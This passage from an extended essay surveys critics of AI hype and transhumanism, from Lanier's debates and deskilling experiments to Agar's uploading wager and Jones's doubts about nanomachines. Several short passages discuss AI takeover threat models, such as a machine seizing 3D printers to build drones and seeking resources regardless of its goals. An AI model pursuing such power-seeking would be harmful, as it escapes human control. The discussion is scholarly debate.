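Lanier went too far when he said there was no way to know how much of this was measurement and how much was manipulation. A company can withhold recommendations from a random group of customers and compare their choices with those of other customers. The baseline would be imperfect, since earlier recommendations would already have shaped the group's friendships and habits. Customers would also have to rely on the company to report the result truthfully, so his complaint holds for them.

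Lanier thought the same belief misled engineers. He described a student who had built an "intelligent" machine for choosing people's drinks, with elaborate software that users found hard to operate. People could measure how well the machine served drinks, but not whether it was intelligent. He also wrote that IBM could have presented the computer it built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as a new kind of search engine. In his view, the company would have deserved just as much credit, and the public would have better understood how to use the technology.

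Martine Rothblatt, who founded a satellite radio company and commissioned a robot modelled on her wife, gave the most direct answer to this argument in the 2016 debate. She said people would choose good AI and reject the bad, just as they refuse to buy stoves that explode. But people can only reject bad AI if they can tell it is bad, and a slightly worse film recommendation is much harder to notice than an explosion. If Lanier is right that people lower their standards to suit the program, they become less able to reject bad AI the more they use it.

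### What experiments can test

Researchers have begun to test whether people lose ability when they rely on a program. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4, another with a tutoring version designed to protect learning by giving hints, and a control group with neither. During practice, students with the ordinary interface earned grades 48 percent higher than the control group's, and those with the tutoring version 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary interface scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

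In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults. They asked 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave a random half an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and those without it 67 percent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. The sample was small, and a same-day quiz cannot show how long the difference lasts.

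Both experiments are relevant to the middle stage of the process Lanier describes, in which a person becomes less capable while the work seems to be going well. The study of Turkish students is the closer match, because their practice grades rose while their learning fell behind. The two AI groups in that study used the same model, so the difference between them came from how the tools were designed. This fits Lanier's view that the techniques are harmless in themselves and that people should demand better tools.

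The evidence gives less support to Lanier's claim about belief. Students in both AI groups knew that they were using AI, and only one group did worse in the exam. Neither research team varied what it told people about the program, so neither study shows whether calling software intelligent makes people trust it more or hold its makers less responsible. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same program, describing it to one as an artificial intelligence and to the other as a statistical tool, and then introducing errors to see which group catches more.

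### The translators behind the program

The economic half of Lanier's argument begins with machine translation. In his Edge talk, he said that researchers tried for decades to write a compact algorithm that could translate between two languages using little more than two dictionaries. They took the idea from Noam Chomsky's work, which suggested that language had a small and elegant core. Lanier considered this a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody could make it work. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere turned to a very large collection of existing translations, called a corpus. Their programs matched phrases in a new document with phrases that people had already translated, and assembled a readable translation from the pieces.

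The corpus needs constant additions because slang and current events change. According to Lanier, companies therefore copied examples from millions of translators every day, without their knowledge and without paying them. Meanwhile, the translators' incomes and prospects were declining. Lanier rejected the comparison, often made by people who dismiss such losses, with the makers of buggy whips, who lost their trade when cars replaced horses. He argued that the translation program still needs translators, whereas cars do not need buggy whips.

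Lanier argued that presenting a program as a freestanding intelligence hides the people whose decisions it draws on. In his account, the public sees a clever machine, and the money goes to whoever owns the largest computers. He compared the owners to a priesthood that grows rich on offerings to its god. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a sympathetic commentary, applied the argument to search engines and music recommendations, which also compress the decisions of people the user never sees. It concluded that human intelligence was not becoming superfluous, and that companies had captured it and sold it under another name.

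Lanier rejected the usual defence that translators, like everyone else, get free or cheap services in return. He argued that a civilisation also needs formal income. A musician who lives from one performance to the next earns nothing on a day when her child is ill. People invented savings, employment and property because everyone is sometimes unable to work, and a free translation service provides none of these.

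Lanier was right that translation programs depended on human examples. He is less convincing when he says the myth of AI explains why nobody paid for them. Companies had a simpler reason not to pay, since they could get the examples for nothing. He said that recording musicians, photographers and investigative journalists had suffered a similar fate, but this comparison weakens his argument. Companies did not have to call a music download intelligent to ruin a musician's income. The myth may still make it harder for translators to demand payment, since few people will support workers they do not know exist.

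He also generalised too quickly. On the day of the 2016 debate, a Google program that had studied many human games beat a champion at Go, and Lanier named the players as another group whom companies should pay. A year later Google's DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger than its predecessor by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Translation differs from Go because people decide what words mean, and those meanings keep changing.

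Hughes, who argued against Lanier in the debate, expected machines to eventually do every job better than people. He thought few things were more futile than forcing someone to do a job that a machine could do faster and more safely, and he proposed a basic income, which he had long supported. Lanier replied that Hughes was factually wrong, because translators were still necessary, and that it would be a lie to pay people an allowance as if they were useless. He also expected any agency that made these payments to attract corruption. Rothblatt, Hughes's debate partner, did not share his expectation about machines. She pointed to farm workers, whose descendants had found more interesting jobs after the tractor arrived. Andrew Keen, a critic of the internet business who was on Lanier's side, noted that Hughes was celebrating the end of work while Rothblatt was promising more of it.

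In his best reply, Hughes accepted Lanier's description of artificial intelligence. He said that if it is a crystallised form of what people collectively know, then people who distrust its promise also distrust human intelligence. He agreed that it should not be in private hands, but called that "a different question". Lanier thought the two questions were the same, because an owner who can present the contributors' work as the machine's own does not need to share the proceeds.

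By this point the two men disagreed mainly about how to share the money. Lanier wanted companies to pay each contributor, and Hughes wanted governments to pay everyone. A basic income need not imply that anybody is useless, because a government could justify it as a return on knowledge the whole population had supplied. That would meet Lanier's demand for acknowledgement. His worry about corruption also applies to his own plan, since somebody would have to decide how much each translator's sentences were worth.

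Matsakis (2016), in *How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics*, reported that before the debate 30 percent of the audience supported the motion "Don't trust the promise of artificial intelligence", 41 percent opposed it and 29 percent were undecided. Afterwards 59 percent supported it. A writer for IEET, Hughes's own institute, was surprised by the size of the swing and suspected that the motion was badly framed. The wording did allow Lanier and Keen to praise the technology while attacking the promise. The result shows that they persuaded one New York audience, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

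### Whether machines are only tools

Lanier's account of human habits does not depend on whether any machine is ever conscious, but he often ran the two subjects together. In 2014 he said that the greatest threat from AI came from its "not actually existing", which sounds like a claim about what machines are. He was more careful in the manifesto, where he asked readers to imagine a "circle of empathy" that each person draws around the beings that deserve respect and rights. He left computers outside his own circle and gave practical reasons, but admitted that the choice was ultimately a matter of faith. Utopia or Dystopia noted that he thought humanlike machines were likely by about 2100.

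Lanier's main practical reason for regarding programs as tools was that people who do so will complain when a program works badly. That is good advice for buying software, but a belief can be useful without being true. If a machine did have experiences, treating it as a tool would still lead to better software, but it would be morally wrong.

In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier's manifesto on Edge, Kurzweil agreed that no instrument could detect consciousness without philosophical assumptions built into it, and he liked the phrase "circle of empathy". He objected to Lanier's scepticism about progress. Lanier had argued that software does not improve as hardware does. For example, ten years earlier a program had taken an hour to index the files on his laptop. His new laptop was faster in every respect but needed all night, because the disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed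 of its connection and because doubling the data usually more than doubles the work.

Kurzweil called this "engineer's pessimism", the error of people so absorbed in today's difficulties that they miss the trend. In 1985, he wrote, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many laughed at the plan to finish it within fifteen years. If the pace doubled every year, the work would indeed be complete in the fourteenth year. But the biochemists knew how long the genome was. Lanier said in 2014 that nobody knows how far away an understanding of the mind is, so nobody can work out when it will arrive just from knowing that research is accelerating. Kurzweil's reply also does not address the cases of the borrowers and translators, because people can defer to bad software whether or not better software is coming.

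Other transhumanists were more willing to concede some points. Anders Sandberg (2000), a Swedish researcher active in the movement, was not greatly impressed by the manifesto but found some of its points "rather tonic". He agreed that much writing about the technological end times was badly thought out, including some of his own.

By 2014 Lanier was arguing against people who feared superhuman machines as well as those who looked forward to them. He asked his audience to imagine cheap drones that kill people, sent either by teenagers or terrorists or by an artificial intelligence that has taken over 3D printers. Lanier said that who sends the drones makes no difference, because the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He thought that society has to control the drones in either case, and that talk of AI helped people avoid this uncomfortable political task.

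*Three Misconceptions in Edge.org's Conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), published by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, replied that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Lanier's example supports the reply. The teenagers in his first version have to get their drones somehow, and the machine in the second gets them by seizing the printers, which takes intelligence. He is right that governments should control such weapons whoever might launch them. But governments can only control the actuators they have thought of, and a more intelligent opponent would look for others.

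The psychologist Steven Pinker, commenting on Lanier's talk, gave him some support. Pinker thought that people who imagined machines seizing power were projecting the psychology of an aggressive male primate onto intelligence, when being smart does not mean having any particular goal. MIRI agreed with Pinker about intelligence and goals, but it based its fears on Bostrom's argument about resources, which does not assume that machines have human passions and applies even to a machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi. Lanier treated the fear of AI as a product of the belief that machines are persons, but if MIRI is right, someone could reject that belief entirely and still have reason to be afraid.

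The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to confident statements about what machines would not do. In a comment quoted on LessWrong, he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell did not claim that this proved AI dangerous, but it gives some readers less reason to be reassured by Lanier's point about the unknown distance, which may turn out to be short.

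The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about responsibility for machines that already exist. Kevin Kelly had remarked that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, and MIRI answered with the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated algorithms nearly bankrupted it faster than any human could react. Lanier could have used the same case to support his claim in the 2016 debate that a smart machine that hurts people is no different in any important way from a malfunctioning one, because somebody engineered both of them badly.

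Lanier and Hughes disagreed more deeply about personhood. Lanier compared technology companies to governments and wanted something like a separation of church and state, in which the companies would not impose any belief about which things are conscious. He thought people should be free to fall in love with their computers or to dump them in the East River. Hughes answered that the law has to define who counts as a person, and asked whether Lanier wanted no law even on who is alive and who is dead. Lanier insisted that people must have latitude to decide such things for themselves. But the freedom to throw a computer into a river assumes that it is property, and a court deciding whether a computer was a person could not leave the answer to its owner.

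## Defences of human nature against a posthuman future

Lanier and Hughes argued about whether a machine could be a person. Other critics asked whether people should want machine minds to succeed them, or want to become such minds themselves. Richard Jones doubted that engineers could achieve this, but these critics mostly set that question aside. Some defended human nature as it is, the position Carrico rejected when he criticised bioconservatives. Others thought that people had never had a fixed nature, and disliked the posthuman future for other reasons.

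### Rubin on progress

In *Eclipse of Man*, Charles Rubin argued that transhumanist progress benefits no one because it ends with human beings gone. A new medicine, by contrast, is progress for patients because they are still there afterwards, in better health. A reviewer in the *Claremont Review of Books* compared the transhumanist idea of progress to persuading birds to become aeroplanes. The aeroplanes may fly faster, but this does not benefit the birds if none of them remain.

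The argument fits Vinge's singularity especially well. To call a change progress, somebody has to compare life before and after it by a standard that applies to both. If Vinge was right about the opaque wall, no human can understand life beyond it well enough to make that comparison, so nobody is entitled to call the singularity progress for humans. Life after it might be wonderful, but a forecaster who says the future is unforeseeable has no grounds for promising that.

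Rubin looked to fiction for a fuller picture of such a future. Catholic World Report's *To Be, Or Not To Be (Human)* discusses one of his examples, Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which human parents have superhuman children who give up their bodies and merge into a single mind. The rest of humanity loses the will to live, and the children's transformation destroys the Earth, so only the new mind could be said to benefit.

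Transhumanists can reply that growing up is usually good for a child, even though a five-year-old does not understand most of what adults care about. The same person lives through both stages and can look back and judge, so the comparison helps transhumanists who expect to change by small steps, but not those who expect machines to replace people. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted replacement and called intelligent machines our "mind children". Parents can be glad of a child's life without living it, and a galaxy of flourishing machines might be good even with no humans in it. Rubin's argument leaves this possibility open, but it counts against anyone who promotes such a future as a benefit to living people.

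In an earlier essay for The New Atlantis, Rubin described a "rhetoric of extinction" and noted that books promoting a posthuman future often begin with sick and disabled people. Michael Chorost, for example, went deaf, received a cochlear implant and concluded that he was a cyborg. Rubin observed that Chorost was pleased to hear roughly what other people hear and did not regret missing the high notes that dogs hear. If a norm of health explains why the implant is good, Rubin argued, the same norm could justify refusing technologies that exceed it. This does not follow, because a norm can set a minimum without setting a maximum. Hardly anyone, for instance, objects to telescopes because they show more than a healthy eye can see.

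Rubin was more persuasive about what might happen if the technologies worked. The journalist Joel Garreau had imagined a "Heaven" in which they fulfil their advocates' hopes and a "Hell" in which they fail or escape control. Rubin complained that Garreau hardly considered whether success might be hellish. He wrote that a rule against harming others assumes an equality and solidarity that would no longer exist, and that without them only power would govern relations between posthumans. Great inequality need not lead to cruelty, since adults care for infants who have no power over them. But humans evolved to do so, and nobody knows whether a machine would care for humans.

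*Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man*, a hostile review in Issues in Science and Technology, called Rubin's case haphazard. The reviewer grouped him with Leon Kass, who had written of the "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that disgust at an innovation is a reason to reject it. The comparison is unfair to Rubin's argument about progress, which a reader can accept without feeling any disgust.

### Agar's wager

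Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, thought humans could have good reason to refuse a posthuman life even if posthumans would enjoy it. His book *Humanity's End* (2010) makes what he called a "species-relativist" case against radical enhancement. On this view, what is worth wanting depends partly on the kind of being one is, so a superintelligent machine's satisfaction with its life gives a human no reason to become one. Danaher discussed this case in *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011). *Humanity's End* also contains a wager about mind uploading, which Agar (2011) set out again in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*.

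Kurzweil expected people to replace more and more of the brain with electronics. A commentary on IEET read Agar's argument as applying only to copying a whole brain, but his 2011 paper also applies it to gradual replacement, once circuits become the main vehicle of a person's thought. With either method, Kurzweil's position depends on strong AI, the view that a computer could really think. According to weak AI, a computer can only simulate thought, just as it can simulate a volcano without erupting.

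The American philosopher John Searle attacked strong AI with his Chinese Room thought experiment. He imagines sitting in a room and receiving slips of paper covered with marks that mean nothing to him. He uses a rule book in English to work out which marks to send back. The marks are Chinese characters, and the people outside receive sensible answers to their questions, yet Searle understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer, which also follows rules for handling symbols, understands nothing either. If he is right, an upload could behave just like the original person while having no experience at all, and the person would die in being uploaded.

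Agar's argument required only that Searle might be right. Kurzweil admitted, as he had in his reply to Lanier, that measurement alone could not settle questions about consciousness, and Agar took this to mean that reasonable people could disagree. Agar suspected that many philosophers of mind would reject Searle's argument, but he thought they should be modest about their conclusions. He thought that someone who is 80 percent confident that computers can think should still take seriously the 20 percent chance that they can't when her life is at stake.

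He then compared four outcomes. A person who refuses to upload lives on whether Kurzweil or Searle is right, and can still have any enhancements that leave the brain intact. A person who uploads and destroys her brain gains a far greater mind if Kurzweil is right, but dies if Searle is right. Danaher noted in the second part of *Should we Upload Our Minds?* that the crucial premise is that uploading has a lower expected payoff than refusing.

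Agar defended this premise by arguing that candidates for uploading would have a lot to lose. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey hoped that medicine would soon add more than a year to people's lives for every year they lived. Agar thought this would probably happen before uploading became possible, so most candidates would be healthy people with perhaps a thousand years ahead of them. He made an exception for people who were already dying.

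He also thought they would gain less than Kurzweil supposed. Most people do not consider a hundred million dollars a hundred times better than one million, because the first million buys much of what they want. Modest enhancement would likewise bring health, long life and an easier time learning foreign languages, and people have few desires that only a vastly greater mind could satisfy. Radical enhancement might even be worse if it left parents able to protect their children but no longer interested in doing so.

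Agar doubted that an experiment would settle whether an uploaded mind is conscious. Surgeons might replace the part of the brain that does arithmetic, but the patient could not easily tell whether the implant was thinking or merely delivering answers. Asking people who had already uploaded would not help either, since an unconscious upload would also insist that it was conscious.

### Putting numbers on the wager

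Death counts as 0, refusing to upload is worth R, and surviving as an upload is worth U. If the chance of surviving is p, uploading has an expected value of p × U. It is the better bet only if p × U is greater than R, which means U must be greater than R / p. With Agar's 80 percent chance, surviving as an upload has to be worth more than 1.25 times as much as refusing. The values below are invented.

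| Candidate | Chance of surviving | Value of refusing | Value of surviving as an upload | Expected value of uploading | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, small gain | 80% | 100 | 110 | 88 | Refuse |
| Healthy, large gain | 80% | 100 | 200 | 160 | Upload |
| Healthy, small gain, little doubt | 99% | 100 | 110 | 108.9 | Upload |
| Dying | 80% | 5 | 110 | 88 | Upload |
| Healthy, uploaded life worse | 99% | 100 | 90 | 89.1 | Refuse |

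Agar said that a 20 percent doubt, or even a smaller one, made uploading irrational. That is true only if the gain from uploading is small or negative. Raising the value of a successful upload from 110 to 200 reverses his conclusion, even if the probability that Searle is right stays the same. Agar's argument therefore depends at least as much on his claim about what people want as on the Chinese Room.

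Agar's comparison with money does not establish that claim. He contrasted a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, so the larger prize was a hundred times less likely. In the wager, the larger reward has an 80 percent chance and the smaller one is certain. Even if someone valued a mind a million times more powerful at only twice a normal life, uploading would still be the better bet. Many people might value it less than that, but Agar has not shown that valuing it that highly would be irrational.

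The Oxford philosopher Neil Levy objected to the wager in *Searle's Wager* (*AI & Society*, 2011), arguing that people cannot avoid every action that might kill them and that uploading was probably less dangerous than Agar thought. Danaher, writing for IEET, explained that Levy had focused on a passage in the book where Agar seemed to require only some chance that Searle was right. Levy's objection defeats that version, since anyone who crosses a road accepts some chance of dying. In his own 2011 paper, Agar repeated the passage but added that the probabilities matter, because neither choice offers an infinite reward like heaven in Pascal's wager on God. This makes the argument more reasonable, but it no longer rules out uploading for everyone who has doubts.

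Agar's four outcomes leave out at least two possibilities, both of which favour refusing to upload. An upload might be conscious but a different person, so the original would be dead even though Searle was wrong. In a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the writer Gwern warned that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. If that outcome is worth −10,000, even a 1 percent chance of it lowers the expected value of uploading by 100.

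Agar also claimed in *Humanity's End* that fear of death would dominate greatly extended lives, which weakens the wager. If he is right, the long life a person keeps by refusing to upload is worth less, so a smaller reward would make uploading the better bet. In *Life in Over-abundance*, Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014) found his assumptions about attitudes to risk dubious and thought such fear unlikely to dominate. Their criticism therefore helps his case against uploading.

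A person could avoid the risk of death by uploading a copy and keeping the original brain. Agar replied that humans would then have to live alongside increasingly powerful uploads. He allowed that Hughes's democratic transhumanism might work where the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people was moderate and steady. But he saw little chance of a stable agreement between people whose powers hardly change and minds whose powers grow exponentially. This objection assumes that Kurzweil is right about exponential growth, but it does not depend on Searle's argument and applies equally to machines that were never anybody's upload.

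### The Metanexus essays

In April 2008 scholars from several disciplines discussed transhumanism at a workshop at Arizona State University. The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson collected five of the papers in a special issue of the *Global Spiral*, the Metanexus Institute's online magazine, as the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford recorded in *On "Engaging Transhumanism"* (2008). In her introduction, *Engaging Transhumanism*, she asked whether transhumanism extended or negated Enlightenment humanism. She thought it combined a low opinion of life in a human body with a fantasy of escape.

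The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had told an earlier seminar in the same project that human nature is largely fixed. Even if they were right, people could still build machine minds, which would have no evolved nature. Several of the 2008 contributors did not think human nature was fixed. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, admired British researchers who had treated the brain as just another organ, and found transhumanism unimaginative by comparison.

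In Metanexus' *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?*, the philosopher of technology Don Ihde criticised four "idols", including Paradise (the belief in technology without drawbacks) and Prediction. He observed that artificial hips wear out and that his own hearing aids could not suppress the noise of a dinner party. He did not object to the posthuman future as unnatural or as an act of pride, and pointed out that tools are far older than modern humans and that cooking may have helped to give people smaller teeth. A faithful copy of a mind would also include its faults, and Ihde asked whether Moravec would be any better if he downloaded himself, or whether everyone would be stuck with "a possibly flawed Moravec now and forever".

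Ihde was less careful with evidence. He cited a survey of 1,500 technological predictions from 1890 to 1940, fewer than a third of which came true, and remarked that tossing a penny gives better odds. But an invention can fail in many more ways than a penny toss, so a success rate near one third may be quite good. He also argued that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Kasparov was playing against both the machine and its programmers, who adjusted it between games. That describes the match fairly, but Good's argument concerns a machine that could also do the programmers' work.

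Max More, a co-founder of an early branch of transhumanism, replied in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism* that Ihde's idols were mostly a straw man, especially Paradise and Prediction. On IEET, Blackford agreed that people should be very sceptical of precise short-term predictions, but said he had already known that and disliked the language of idol worship. Ihde's criticism did apply to Kurzweil, who gave dates for his predictions and promised unlimited life.

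Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, accepted the transhumanist idea that humans and technology have evolved together, but in Metanexus' *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism* she objected to treating the mind as information that can leave the body without changing. She argued that Claude Shannon's mathematical definition of information was useful for specific purposes, but that others had wrongly extended it to consciousness. She also noted that transhumanists describe a singularity that breaks with everything before it, yet assume that "we" will be citizens of the future after it. Rubin made a similar objection, but Hayles did not share his defence of human nature. She was reluctant to support the bans proposed by the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, partly because he justified them by appealing to human nature.

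Hayles used fiction to show what the forecasters had left out. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, uploaded people cannot bear to discover that they are programs, and within fifteen minutes they kill themselves or try to. The novel suggests an outcome missing from Agar's table, in which the upload is conscious and wishes it were dead, but it is not evidence of how uploads would feel, since Egan could just as easily have invented contented ones. Hayles also complained that transhumanists seldom discussed who would have access to their technologies. Blackford told IEET that the fair points she made should be familiar to many transhumanists, and Hughes had written about access at length.

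Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher, was more willing to defend humanism. In *H-: Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, published by Metanexus, he argued that people who treat the mind as a machine claim almost divine power to redesign it, while reducing themselves to mechanisms. He asked on what basis such a creature could choose its new form if its purposes are only the workings of a mechanism. He concluded that the pride of scientific humanism leads to "the obsolescence of mankind". Dupuy thought that religion and science had together removed the limits set by a sacred or natural order, so he did not appeal to one and argued instead that a free society has to limit itself.

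A mind can still have reasons when we know how it works. A patient who takes medicine for depression treats her mood as a mechanism but still has good reason to want relief. Dupuy's question is harder to answer when the redesign includes a person's values, because she would then judge the result by standards the designers had chosen. Agar's parent who no longer cares about her children, for example, might be perfectly content.

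Dupuy ended with the Greek myth of Alcmena, whom Zeus visited in the exact form of her husband Amphitryon. The god had every quality she loved in her husband, yet she loved Amphitryon. Dupuy concluded that people love a particular person rather than a list of characteristics. Anyone who agrees has a reason to refuse an upload as a substitute for a dead spouse, even if the upload is conscious. The myth is less helpful with gradual replacement, where the family could regard the changing person as the same individual.

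### Posthuman dignity

The *Global Spiral* published ten replies in February 2009, seven of them by members of Hughes's institute, according to IEET's *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009). In Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, Blackford thought the theologian Ted Peters and other critics had mostly repeated truths that transhumanists already knew.

In a passage quoted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, the philosopher Mark Walker presented transhumanism as a moral claim that people ought to improve human biology, including its capacity for virtue, rather than as a forecast. He argued that creating posthumans was the safest course, because more and more people would be able to cause catastrophes, especially with biotechnology, and only draconian measures could suppress the knowledge needed to do so. As The New Atlantis reported,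 he thought posthumans would probably have little more capacity for evil than humans had or would soon have. This might be true of moderately enhanced people, but it is hard to believe of a superintelligence.

Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", first published in 2005, distinguished the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade people from the fear that posthumans would harm those who remained human. He argued that dignity depends on what a being is and can become, not on its origins, so posthumans could have dignity without humans losing theirs. He also thought that societies already contain people of very unequal abilities and could make room for enhanced people too.

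This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only humans can have dignity. Rubin and Agar could accept it and still deny that humans would gain anything by giving way to posthumans. The point about unequal abilities is also weaker when applied to machines, because the differences among people are small compared with the gap between a human and Chalmers's AI++. On Bostrom's own later account of machine goals, a superintelligence might have no quality that humans would recognise as dignity, and no interest in respecting human dignity.

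## Jones: the physics, the history and the effect on policy

Agar's wager assumes that somebody will one day offer to upload a mind. Richard Jones, a professor of physics at the University of Sheffield, doubted that anyone now alive would receive such an offer. His *Against Transhumanism* (2016), a free 54-page e-book, collects several of his blog posts and a magazine article from 2008. When he announced it, he called transhumanism "technically wrong, ideologically suspect, and damaging to the way we talk about technology".

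### Machines built atom by atom

Kurzweil relied for much of what he promised on very small robots that would repair cells, connect brains to computers and scan a living brain from the inside. The idea came mainly from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who set it out in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. Their microscopic gears and bearings would be made of diamond or a similarly stiff material.

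Making anything large in this way would take an enormous number of machines. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, gave the example of a new pancreas, which has at least 80 billion cells of about 10¹⁴ atoms each. A single machine placing a million of these 8 × 10²⁴ atoms every second would need about 250 billion years. The proposed solution was an "assembler" that first builds a copy of itself. If the copies also make copies, 60 doublings produce about 10¹⁸ assemblers, which could place all the atoms in under ten seconds. Drexler and his colleagues later replaced the self-copying machines with tiny production lines, which also addressed the fear that runaway assemblers would consume the living world and leave "grey goo".

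Living cells show that machinery on this scale is possible. The ribosome, for example, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the specified order to make a protein. Drexler reasoned that if evolution could produce such machinery blindly from soft materials, engineers should be able to do much better with stiff materials and deliberate designs.

Jones thought this reasoning ignored how differently matter behaves at that size. In an earlier Physics World article, *The future of nanotechnology*, he described three difficulties for a tiny submarine in the bloodstream. The first is viscosity. Physicists compare it with inertia using the Reynolds number, which is an object's length times its speed times the fluid's density, divided by the fluid's viscosity. For a submarine 100 metres long travelling at 10 metres a second, the number is about a billion, and the vessel glides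 on when its engines stop. For a robot a thousandth of a millimetre long that covers ten times its own length each second, the number is about one hundred-thousandth. Water would be like treacle to such a robot, which would stop almost as soon as its motor did.

Brownian motion is the second difficulty. Water molecules constantly strike anything small from all sides, so the robot would be jostled, its parts would bend and shake, and gears that must fit exactly would not keep their shape. Finally, surfaces attract one another strongly at short distances. The robot would probably stick to the first thing it touched, proteins would stick to the robot, and its moving parts might seize up.

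Cells depend on the same effects. Brownian motion brings molecules together, surface forces hold the ones that fit, and proteins work by changing shape when their surroundings change. Cells also tolerate more variation in their parts than a microprocessor could tolerate in its transistors. In *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, a post on his blog, Jones reported a calculation by the biologist Dennis Bray about a channel that lets potassium through the membrane of a squid's nerve cell. The channel contains four copies of a protein that the cell can alter at up to 13 places. Each copy can therefore take 2¹³, or 8,192, forms, which gives 8,192⁴, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, combinations for the whole channel.

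Jones therefore expected useful nanoscale devices to resemble biology. The pharmaceutical company ALZA, for instance, could already wrap a drug in a tiny shell of fatty molecules that opened where the body needed it. He expected later devices to sense their surroundings and perform simple logical operations with molecules. He thought such medicine was very promising but would fall far short of letting people live indefinitely.

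Jones concluded that nobody knew whether complicated rigid machines could survive in warm water, and that if they worked only in a cold vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". He did not claim that Drexler's machines were impossible, although the magazine's contents page stated that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics". Foresight, an organisation that promotes Drexler's ideas, noted in *which ways to advanced nanotechnology* that Jones had never said this, and quoted his book *Soft Machines* to contradict the claim.

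That last claim went too far. Michael Anissimov, the transhumanist who had debated Carrico, objected in the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*, another of Jones's posts. He argued that an automated factory could pay for itself even if it needed a vacuum and liquid helium, as long as the solar cells and other goods it made worked outside. Jones answered that the cooling would be very expensive and that cheaper liquid nitrogen would not help much. Thermal vibrations shrink only with the square root of absolute temperature, so cooling from about 300 to 77 degrees above absolute zero only halves them. This is a good reason to doubt that the factory would be cheap, but not to dismiss its importance if somebody built one. The medical robots would still have to work in the body, without a vacuum or extreme cold.

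### The reply from Freitas and Merkle

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who designed diamond nanomachines on paper and in computer simulations, published nine objections to Jones's 2008 article. They regarded the difficulties Jones raised as known research problems rather than "showstoppers". Jones answered each objection in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*.

Their most promising suggestion was to put the gears in a sealed housing, away from water and proteins. Manufacturers similarly make computer chips in very clean rooms and seal them for use in dusty offices. Jones replied that a chip can stay sealed because only electrical signals go in and out. A medical robot has to take in and release molecules, so its housing needs openings that admit the right ones and keep out everything else. He had seen no convincing design for such openings. Cells have channels and pumps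 that select molecules, so the openings are possible in principle, but these channels and pumps are soft devices of the kind Jones recommended.

Freitas and Merkle also said that engineers could stop proteins from sticking to a surface, and that diamond was compatible with the body. Jones agreed that polymer coatings work well in a test tube, but pointed out that the body still removes coated drug particles fairly quickly. Diamond coatings on implants do not stop proteins from sticking either. They cause fewer problems in the blood because they attract albumin more than fibrinogen, a protein involved in clotting.

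On friction, they cited superlubricity, in which two stiff surfaces slide past each other almost freely because their atoms do not line up. Jones accepted the effect but doubted that it would help very small parts, because he expected nanoscale diamond parts to be "rather floppy" at body temperature, even though a large block of diamond is stiff. He wanted simulations of how much energy the moving machinery would lose. The two sides also disagreed about whether tiny diamonds keep their structure. Jones cited calculations in which the surfaces of particles little more than a nanometre across rearranged spontaneously.

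A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *the hard limits of hard nanotech* partly answered both points. Adamantane, a ten-atom piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen around it, is stable enough to melt at 270°C and crystallise again. Microscopes with a very fine tip routinely position atoms at room temperature despite thermal noise. The first example shows that small size alone does not ruin diamond. The second helps Drexler less, because the microscope's tip is part of a large, heavy instrument that holds it steady, while an assembler's arm would be attached only to a slightly larger piece of the same shaking machine.

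Neither side could settle the matter, because nobody had built the machines. Jones admitted that none of his objections proved them impossible, but added that something the laws of physics permit may still be unlikely. That point is enough against Kurzweil, because he gave dates for his predictions. Jones also checked Kurzweil's sources for the prediction that nanorobots would provide completely convincing virtual reality by 2030. Kurzweil wrote that researchers had transistors that could communicate with neurons without touching them, but in the experiment he cited, the neurons had to grow directly on the transistors, in a flat layer in a dish. He cited another paper for communication through quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), but it described only how to attach the dots to neurons.

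### Why a wiring map is not enough

Uploading would be difficult even with a perfect scanner. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, Jones defined an upload as a simulation that accurately predicts a particular person's behaviour and convinces observers that it has the person's identity. He left consciousness aside, so his argument does not depend on Searle's.

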